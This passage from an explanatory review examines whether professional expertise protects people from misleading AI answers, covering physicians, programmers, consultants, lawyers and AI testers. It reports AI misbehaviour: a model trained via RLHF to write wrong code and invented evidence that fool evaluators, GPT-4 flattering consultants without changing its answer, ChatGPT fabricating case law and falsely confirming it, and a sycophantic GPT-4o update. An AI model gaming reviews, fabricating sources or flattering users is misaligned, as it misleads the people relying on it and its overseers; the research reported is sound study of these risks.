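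The agentic model's final answers were right in only about 35% of cases. Physicians ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers first, which Yan and colleagues describe as over-reliance in 23.9% of incorrect cases. That term is too strong, because the physicians had to put one of three answers first, even when all three were wrong. A physician may also rank an answer above two worse ones without intending to act on it. The agentic model's right answers came first about 95% of the time, so the rankings did track accuracy. The study had three physicians and didn't test the same answers without their citations, so it can't show how much the citations themselves added.

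### Why a citation might sway an expert whom friendliness does not

None of these trials varied the chatbot's warmth, so they can't show whether a friendlier chatbot would have misled the same physicians more, or whether physicians who are swayed by a citation would resist a compliment. Physicians may plausibly respond differently to citations and compliments, but this is only a hypothesis.

Medical training teaches physicians to ask for the source of a claim and rewards them for doing so, because sourced claims are more often right. Among 192 questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most of the physicians saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of those where they didn't. Relying on citations is therefore a good rule, and it fails only in the minority of cases where a passage fits the topic without proving the answer. Nothing in physicians' training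 suggests that a kind tone signals a correct diagnosis, so they have less reason to give it weight.

A citation can also mislead a physician who checks it. If she opens the passage and finds the right disease and the right drug, she can feel that she has verified the answer even when the passage doesn't support it. Chanda and colleagues suspect that a loosely relevant source is more dangerous than none for this reason. A lay reader might not open the passage. If so, expertise could make a person more vulnerable to this cue, much as people with social science degrees gave credit to a meaningless equation in Eriksson's experiment.

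Interviews with 17 trainee family doctors in Germany, nearly all regular users of AI, partly fit this account (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*). One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Most insisted that the decision remained theirs and said they checked answers against guidelines, the AI's sources and their own knowledge. Yet seven named plausible-sounding answers as a danger, and three admitted that an answer had strongly influenced them, or nearly had. Several blamed working alone, with no senior colleague to ask. They described elaborate, fluent text as persuasive, but interviews can reveal only the influences that people notice.

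There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Citations may affect experts and lay people alike. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' trust. Warmth might also influence physicians in another way. The clinicians who preferred a chatbot's answers in blind ratings also found those answers far more empathetic, and praise for a physician's reasoning could make her less inclined to question the next suggestion.

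A trial could test the hypothesis by giving physicians and lay people the same right and wrong answers in four versions, warm or neutral, with or without a citation that matches the topic but gives no evidence for the answer. If the hypothesis is right, the citation should sway physicians at least as much as lay people, and warmth should sway physicians less. Both groups would need to get about half the questions right unaided, which probably means using everyday medical questions that lay people can answer, with wrong options that physicians find harder to rule out. Otherwise one group would start with so few right answers that wrong advice could barely lower its score, as happened with the family doctors and their photographs of rashes.

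## Programmers, consultants and lawyers checking AI work

A programmer who doubts AI-written code can run it at once, and a lawyer who doubts a citation can look up the case, whereas a physician who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis may wait days for a biopsy. These checks give the same result however friendly or confident the AI sounded. How well programmers and lawyers avoid being swayed by an AI's manner may therefore depend on how often they use such checks and on what the checks miss.

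### Programs trained to pass a quick check

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes answers, people or a stand-in for them score those answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. If raters approve some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce more like them.

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, to judge a small model's solutions to 250 difficult programming problems. The students had ten minutes for each program, could write their own test cases and run the code, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after its training.

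| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that the model got wrong both times. The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 points after training, although the share that were correct barely changed. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the later programs, but with so few people the result is only just significant (p = 0.049). They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the extra errors.

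Before training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and were harder to read because they had more tangled loops and fewer short helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests and were misled.

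In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier one passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure let evaluators find the fault. The later one passed only 26.8% of those tests but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The later programs misled people without any charm, and they looked less polished than the earlier ones. They also differed in substance, so the 18-point rise is not a cue effect. The training involved no human raters. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model therefore learned to write programs that would pass a hurried review. When they rewarded it for full correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

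A second task in the same study is more relevant to manner. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. Training the model raised their approval of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1% with one kind of reward, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the evidence it made up after training more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

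Approval of wrong answers therefore rose by about 24 points for written arguments and 18 for programs that people could run. Being able to run the programs may not explain the difference, because the people, tasks and time limits also differed. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't compare evaluators of different skill.

### Comments beside the code

The programmers in experiments from 2025 and 2026 had a wider range of experience, and two of the experiments varied the explanatory text that came with the code.

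*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) examines a shortcut some researchers have proposed for code review. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. If an AI writes good assertions, a programmer can review one line instead of the whole program. Eighty-six Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

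They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but caught only 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their signal detection sensitivity was about 0.6 and their criterion about −0.33, so they were poor at telling correct assertions from wrong ones and leaned towards accepting both. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Those who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

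One function in the study returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for this function required it to keep repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion fails unless it returns two. A single test with a repeated number would have exposed the error, yet only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it. Of those who saw the correct version, 92% accepted it.

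Some assertions came with a plain-English comment that was exact, too strict, too loose or wrong. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall. Accuracy was lowest with loose comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions. Programmers were right 54.3% of the time with loose comments and 62.7% with no comment, but they were more confident with the loose comments (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005).

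A loose comment may work as a confidence cue, because a short, tidy description makes the code seem easier to understand than it is. But the evidence for harm is thin. The drop in accuracy was significant only in comparison with exact comments (p = 0.037), and the researchers did not correct for testing several kinds of comment. A comment that omits a condition also differs from an exact one in content, not just in manner.

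Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy, whereas senior readers in most of the radiology experiments at least made fewer errors when the advice was wrong. Most participants had between one and ten years of programming experience, so the study doesn't show whether the result holds for veterans. It also doesn't report whether loose comments raised confidence less among the more experienced participants, which would test whether experience protects against them.

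In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem alone and then revise their work with a solution from ChatGPT, which came either with or without comments. The researchers measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled ChatGPT's. They predicted that comments would sway experts less than beginners, but comments increased adoption regardless of expertise.

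That is weak evidence against expertise protecting programmers. With 173 participants, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an influence of expertise only if the effect of comments differed by at least about 0.85 standard deviations between programmers one standard deviation above average in expertise and those one below. Half the participants had three years of programming experience or less. Every ChatGPT solution was correct, so adopting one was not a mistake. Comments also make code easier to understand, which is a good reason to use it.

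The participants could also run code against ten hidden tests and see whether it passed. Comments still influenced how much of the AI's code they adopted, so being able to test code doesn't by itself make presentation irrelevant.

Experience seems to affect whether programmers trust AI more than themselves. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) examined scientists who write code for their research. Those with less than about four years of programming experience had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience had more confidence in themselves. Both groups may have judged their own abilities correctly.

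### What a test settles

In a test, the programmer specifies an input and the expected output, and the computer compares that output with what the code returns. For example, a programmer testing a function that splits a restaurant bill evenly might enter a bill of 90 and three diners, and expect 30. If the code returns 27, the test fails regardless of any reassuring comment beside the code.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass covers only the inputs that someone tried. If a wrong program fails on half of all inputs, it will pass three randomly chosen tests about 12% of the time. If it fails on a tenth of inputs, it will pass all three 73% of the time. Tests that people write in a hurry aren't random. The program in the study by Wen and colleagues that passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests would have passed three random ones only about 2% of the time. It passed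 the evaluators' tests because they chose simple inputs, the kind that training had rewarded the model for handling.

Expertise ought to help most in choosing tests for AI code. An experienced developer may know to try an empty list, a repeated value or a very large number. None of these experiments measured whether experienced developers choose better tests, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

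Many programmers skip formal tests when they check AI code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who use AI for programming, 73.3% said they ran the code and checked its output, but only 26.7% said they used unit tests, which check small parts of a program against expected results. A quarter said they read every line before running the code. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 75.9% had received outdated but confidently worded answers.

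Running code without comparing its output to a known answer is a much weaker check than a unit test. It reveals crashes, but if the output is a neat chart or a believable number, the programmer is again judging by appearance. The scientists in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* mostly used informal checks like this, and their choice of check varied little with experience. Their confidence in their evaluations was unrelated to which checks they used or how many.

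Time is one reason for the gap. According to *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), developers tend to avoid reading code closely when their priority is finishing the task. Presentation is another reason. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), developers listing their difficulties with multi-file AI changes complained of "overconfidence and gaslighting". They also pointed out that an AI's confidence may vary widely across a change but every part is presented the same way, so reviewers can't tell which parts to check most closely.

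A programmer can save time by asking the AI to write the tests as well. But if the AI has misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its code, and the code will then pass them. Someone still has to read the tests to judge whether they are right. The programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues had a very similar job, and they missed half of the errors.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

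Business strategy rarely allows a check as clear-cut as a unit test. A consultant can recompute a profit margin but can't look up which brand a company should invest in. She may question the AI about its reasoning instead, but its replies can show the same warmth, sincerity or confidence as its first answer.

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Kellogg, Lakhani and colleagues studied exchanges between Boston Consulting Group consultants and GPT-4. The consultants received financial data and interview notes about a fictitious company, used GPT-4 to analyse its clothing brands, and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged every exchange.

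Accounts of the study differ about its size. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. So does Skills4Good AI, a training company, which also reports 132 validation attempts. The figures are consistent if 244 consultants did the task and 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's answers, which is how Walsh's description reads. In that case, the 72 averaged fewer than two attempts each, and about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, though they may have checked its work in other ways.

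The researchers sorted the attempts into checking a fact, exposing an inconsistency, and pushing back with an alternative. They coded GPT-4's replies for 14 persuasive tactics. State of AI, a business briefing, lists these under Aristotle's headings of credibility, logic and emotion. The tactics included unrequested tables, displays of effort, and corrections of small points that left the conclusion unchanged. Several match the cues in the experiments on persona. Praise such as "Your sharp eye for detail is precisely what makes this collaboration so effective" is a warmth cue. An apology is a sincerity cue, although the researchers counted it as an appeal to credibility.

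Walsh describes three stages in GPT-4's responses. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 supported it with more statistics and other information. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort and transparency, but kept the same recommendation. When questioned further, it combined all of these approaches. In one reply it apologised for "the confusion" and then blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.

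GPT-4 apologised but repeated its original answer, whereas a colleague who apologises for an error usually corrects it. A consultant who took the apology as a sign that the model had reconsidered would have been wrong, and training in business analysis gives no particular defence against that mistake. She would have to compare the new recommendation with the old one.

We don't know how far the AI's rhetoric changed anyone's decision, because the study had no comparison group in which the AI met challenges by plainly restating its answer or honestly conceding. It also had no lay group to compare with the consultants. The abstract of the researchers' own article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, is suitably careful and suggests only that floods of unrequested data "could overwhelm" users. State of AI goes well beyond the evidence in claiming that the consultants who push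 hardest are the most likely to give in.

The escalation may also reflect which conversations continued. Consultants presumably stopped asking when they got a satisfactory answer, so the later stages come from conversations in which GPT-4 hadn't given one, and these may have gone badly from the start. Arguing further is also the right response when a challenge is mistaken. Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, doubts that the task has a correct answer, and remarks that a business student might equally defend a position against a professor.

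Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023. Later models may behave quite differently when challenged. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5 did but remained very persuasive, so a model that flatters less is not necessarily less influential.

The researchers advise professionals to check AI work outside the chat. That advice is sound even if the rhetoric changed few decisions, because a model asked to confirm its own claim is not an independent source.

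### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have an excellent external check on AI work because every published decision has a citation. With access to a legal database, they can usually find out in a minute whether a case exists. The law professors who preferred AI answers in blind comparisons had been asked not to look anything up, but a practising lawyer has a duty to do so. Court records show that some lawyers don't check, and that others check but explain away the result.

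In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. The airline argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about thirty years of experience, used ChatGPT to research Mata's reply. Schwartz usually worked in state courts, but this case depended on federal law and an international treaty on air travel. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the reply.

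The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find several of the cases cited in the filing, and the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered copies. The two opposing lawyers submitted supposed extracts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. Charlotin's public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated items of case law for this case.

Schwartz had tried to check. He testified that he had looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the earlier confusion and claimed to have double-checked and found the case in the main legal databases.

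The reply contained both a sincerity cue and a confidence cue, and its reader was an experienced lawyer outside his usual field. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes Judge Castel's finding that the two lawyers acted in bad faith, based on "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. On that view, they had reason to suspect the truth and avoided learning it, so the case doesn't prove that an AI's manner can deceive an expert. Castel imposed a penalty of $5,000 in June 2023.

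Such cases are now common. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number of decisions in Charlotin's database at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill counted the American entries that involved a lawyer.

| Year of decision | US entries involving a lawyer |
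|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

One undated entry brings the total to 587, which includes warnings and orders to explain as well as punishments. The database marks 116 as professional sanctions, and 158 carry a financial penalty or an award of costs, with a median of $3,000.

Most entries in the database don't identify the AI, but of the 117 that do, about half name ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools gave false information at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents. Lawyers have some reason to trust a tool that carries a familiar publisher's name, since they have relied on that publisher's databases for years. But a federal appeals court warned in an April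 2026 ruling that the risk of error remains even when trusted legal technology providers sponsor the tool.

Looking up a citation establishes that the case exists, but not that it supports the argument. Skills4Good AI gives the example of a fictional litigator whose AI cites a real decision on exclusion clauses. She doubts that it fits and questions the AI, which thanks her, calls the problem a nuance and adds three more authorities. She finds the mismatch only when she reads the decision, which covers consumer contracts, while her case concerns a commercial one. Legal expertise matters for judging whether a case fits, but any clerk could check that it exists. Under an amendment to Florida's court rules, filings must include verification that the authorities exist and that the lawyer has cited them accurately.

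Lawyers also can't catch every fabrication by searching a database of cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal, which a lawyer can catch only by checking the trial record.

### What the court records miss

Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI, checked its citations and filed a sound document, because a sound document produces no ruling about AI. The growth in the database could come from more lawyers using AI, from judges and opponents looking harder for errors, or from lawyers becoming more careless.

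The database also can't show whether lawyers do better than lay people, because the number of filings each group made with AI help is unknown. People who represented themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers for 587. If lawyers had made 100,000 filings with AI help and self-represented people 20,000, the rates would be 0.6% and 4.4%, and legal training would look like a strong safeguard. If the two totals were swapped, the rates would be 2.9% for lawyers and 0.9% for self-represented people. Even a reliable difference in these rates would only measure errors, so it would not show whether an AI's manner sways lawyers less.

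Detection is also uneven. Opposing lawyers often find the false citations, but a filing that nobody opposes gets less scrutiny. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case where opposing lawyers found them and a judge ordered the lawyer responsible to pay those lawyers nearly $39,000. The size of a penalty doesn't indicate how badly an AI misled someone, because courts often base it on what the lawyer did afterwards. In February 2026, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

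The records seldom show why a lawyer failed to check. Some lawyers may have found the AI convincing, while others may have been too close to a deadline to form an opinion about the citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. One of them said he had received the document at the last minute, and the judge fined only the other two. Such haste would lead to the same false citations even if the AI had written in flat prose, much as time pressure can make clinicians rely on a machine that has no persona.

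Courts could fill part of the gap by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. Software can now help with this, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. If lawyers and self-represented people also had to disclose their use of AI, the audit would yield real error rates for both groups. To find out whether tone played any part, researchers would also need the chat logs. They would have to give lawyers the same false citation in a plain reply and in an apologetic, reassuring one, then count how many looked it up in each case.

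## Reports from trained testers and red-teamers

Red-teamers specialise in how AI systems go wrong, which might help them notice flattery or false confidence even in subjects they don't know. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving trained red-teamers and untrained raters the same outputs in warm and neutral, or confident and tentative, versions. The evidence is mostly individual cases, which can show that something happened but not how often.

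Red-teaming also has looser qualifications than medicine or law. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had only a few months of experience, and the more experienced had one or two years. More than half of the 17 people interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* (2025) had less than a year. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Participants ranged from crowd workers to licensed professionals, and their engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Feffer and colleagues argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. For example, a tester told to extract dangerous information from a chatbot has little reason to record its flattery.

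### Practice at recognising AI text

The nearest controlled comparison tests whether people can tell that an AI wrote something. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had nine freelancers read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The five who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the human ones. The other four, who were nearly as confident, caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 51.7%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others.

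The frequent users had received no training or feedback, so their skill probably came from practice. Training seems to help less than practice. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier research on the older model GPT-3, in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. However, Russell and colleagues tested only five experts, who can't represent all frequent users, and they recruited four of them for having similar backgrounds to the first, who had done almost perfectly.

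The skill can also fail when the AI changes. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI articles in the first three rounds but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-Pro. Russell and colleagues found that this person had relied too much on signs of informality. That matters for testers because informal wording is also a common sign of warmth. By majority vote, the five still caught 29 of the 30 o1-Pro articles.

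A tester can recognise an AI's style without resisting it. For example, they may know that a chatbot calls everyone's question brilliant and still enjoy hearing it about their own.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

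OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. Experienced model designers also talked with the model in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

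The testers seem to have noticed a behaviour that users were rewarding. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An A/B test based partly on the same kind of approval was poorly suited to detecting the resulting sycophancy. The testers' judgement was useful because it didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

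That doesn't show that the testers' expertise made the difference, because testers and users had different tasks. Users reacted to replies to their own questions. Testers judged whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the company's written principles, and lay people given the same task might also have had doubts. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that many users complained soon after the release. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

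OpenAI's account is also weak evidence because the company wrote it after learning that the testers had been right. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers there were, how many objected, or how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and testers who disliked all of them would have been right about this one too. The warning also wasn't specific. OpenAI writes that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

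Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the testers more favorably. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the team had thought the update seemed off, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion was never recorded as a formal test result. But the employees were speaking months later, when they too knew the outcome.

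The testers may have noticed a change in the flattery more than the flattery itself. OpenAI replaced the April update with a version from March, which was also one of the versions that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y". Neither account mentions testers objecting to the March version. If testers compare each update only with the last, a model could become steadily more flattering without any single update seeming wrong to them.

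### Technical knowledge without protection

Blake Lemoine had worked at Google for seven years, mostly on search, and had helped develop an algorithm for removing bias from machine learning systems. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, Google's unreleased chatbot system, for discriminatory language and hate speech. Tiku (2022) reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that during a conversation about religion, Lemoine noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood and decided to press further. He became convinced that it was sentient. Mind Matters News (2022) quotes him as saying that he and LaMDA had "hundreds of conversations".

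He set out his case in a document for Google's executives, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). Lemoine and a collaborator combined nine conversations, held on two days, into what reads as one interview. They shortened and reordered the material and edited some of their own prompts, but kept LaMDA's wording. Near the start, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it wants more people at Google to know it is sentient. Later he tells it the purpose is to convince more engineers that it is a person.

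A chatbot that tries to give a fitting reply will tend to go along with a user's premise. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said LaMDA had been telling her what she wanted to hear. That could equally explain its answers to him.

Lemoine knew the main objections to his claim that LaMDA was sentient. In the interview he suggests that he might be projecting and points out that LaMDA has described things it can't have done, such as being in a classroom. LaMDA replies that it was trying to empathise. A tester would normally record an invented experience as a fault, but Lemoine asked what LaMDA had been trying to communicate and included the exchange in his case for its sentience. As in the experiments on personal references and warning labels, noticing a problem did not prevent it from influencing judgement.

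Lemoine told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and only then tried to prove it by experiment, so this was not simply a failure of technical skill. Engineering also doesn't specially train people to judge whether a statement of feeling is sincere, and even people who detect lies professionally do little better than others.

Others with relevant knowledge disagreed with Lemoine. Two Google executives, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, investigated his claim and dismissed it. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's work on AI ethics, read a shortened version of the document and saw a computer program. AI researchers in general thought Lemoine was wrong, according to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022). Because Google had a commercial interest in whether the chatbot was sentient, and no accepted test could settle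 the question, the case shows only that Lemoine's peers rejected his belief.

At least one reviewer, Agüera y Arcas, had felt the same pull. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he writes that repetitive testing can make a chatbot seem like any other technical system, but that in unscripted conversation it is hard to shake the idea of a "who" on the other side. He still calls LaMDA's statements about its favourite things "bullshitting", because its training rewarded sensible and specific answers whether or not it had any preferences. His account suggests that a knowledgeable person can be moved by a chatbot's apparent sincerity without treating it as evidence.

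In 2023 a software engineer with more than ten years' experience, who had also studied AI safety, published an account of falling in love with a chatbot persona. He had believed that language models were autocomplete and that Lemoine was deluded. Then he set up a romantic persona, talked with it for hours at a time over several days, and came to feel that he was speaking with a person.

He used his knowledge to justify the attachment. He reasoned that a character running on a language model was no less real than a personality running on a brain, and he blamed the persona's mistakes on an unfinished design. He planned to build it a better memory. The attachment ended when he restarted the chat and the persona talked about manipulating people. He had been depressed and had recently ended a relationship, so his state of mind may have mattered more than his training.

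A 2025 case is more severe but provides weaker evidence about expertise. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that Anthony Tan, a software developer in Toronto, spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after ChatGPT persuaded him that he was living in a simulation. Software developers don't necessarily know how language models behave, and a single case of serious illness can't show whether such knowledge would have helped.

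Even people hired to find faults in an AI may form a mild bond with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside red-teamers who tried ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode in 2024 thanked it more often, and said "I'll miss you" when testing ended. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes similar remarks during early testing but doesn't specify whether red-teamers or internal users made them. It calls the remarks apparently benign, and they may have been jokes or good manners. Red-teamers also warned OpenAI that an emotional voice might make false information more persuasive, so the group as a whole knew of the risk.

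### Task, time and review

These people differed in more than their susceptibility to a chatbot's manner.

| Evaluators | Task | Time with the AI | Review by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal testers, 2025 | Judge how the update behaved | "Significant time", length not given | Company weighed their doubts against user data and released the update |
| Voice-mode red-teamers, 2024 | Find faults before release | Not reported | OpenAI noted signs of attachment in early testing |
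| Lemoine, 2021–22 | Test for hate speech, then his own inquiry into sentience | Months, hundreds of conversations | Google rejected his claim |
| Engineer, 2023 | None, private use | Several days, hours at a time | A friend and online readers, afterwards |

The two people who became most convinced or attached had stopped testing in the ordinary sense. Lemoine was trying to make a case for LaMDA, and the engineer wanted an enjoyable companion. One reader of the engineer's account pointed out that he had avoided the persona's odd replies instead of challenging them. When that reader asked the persona how to revive a dead cow, it suggested a necromancer.

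They also talked with the AI for a long time, and an experiment with lay people suggests that longer exposure has mixed effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbot versions that ranged from cold to strongly relationship-seeking, which they talked with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

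Participants' attachment, by contrast, grew. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. They never found those versions more helpful. A tester might therefore become less charmed by a persona over a month and still be sorry to lose it. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone accepted wrong answers, so it can't show whether long exposure makes people easier to mislead.

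Brief tests could also overstate how much people will keep enjoying a warm persona. In its first explanation of the April update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which heavy users of ChatGPT had worse outcomes. But people who were already struggling may have used it more. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade during long conversations, so a tester who stops after ten messages may never see behaviour that a user sees after several hundred.

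A second opinion may help because the reviewer hasn't built the same relationship with the AI. The engineer had read Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA and seen nothing profound in them, yet his own conversations captivated him. But review doesn't always change the first person's mind. Lemoine still believed in AI sentience when Futurism interviewed him later. In OpenAI's case, the testers had the better judgement, but the people who decided on the release overruled them.

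### Which cases become public

Lemoine's belief that a chatbot was alive made international news because people expected a Google engineer to know better. Thousands of engineers use chatbots without forming such a belief, which isn't news, and a shop assistant who came to share Lemoine's view might not make the news either. Published stories therefore overstate how often technically trained people form this belief, both in absolute terms and compared with everyone else.

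After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If software developers were as susceptible as other users, about 150 in every 100,000 would show such signs. The few published accounts by developers don't show whether the rate among developers is close to that, far lower or far higher, because nobody knows what share of those affected write about it.

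The public also hears about only some of testers' successes. It learned of their doubts about GPT-4o because OpenAI had ignored those doubts and had to explain the result. The company has since committed to blocking launches because of such judgements, even when A/B tests look good. If it does so, testers' best catches will become harder for outsiders to see, and their mistaken objections will be just as hard to see, because the company won't need to publicly explain an update it never releases.

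OpenAI could correct much of this by publishing what its testers wrote before every update, including the uneventful ones. Readers could then count how often the testers' unease came before a bad release and how often it was a false alarm. To find out whether the testers' training matters, OpenAI would also have to ask ordinary users the same question about the same versions. So far, those users have mostly told the company whether they liked the replies.
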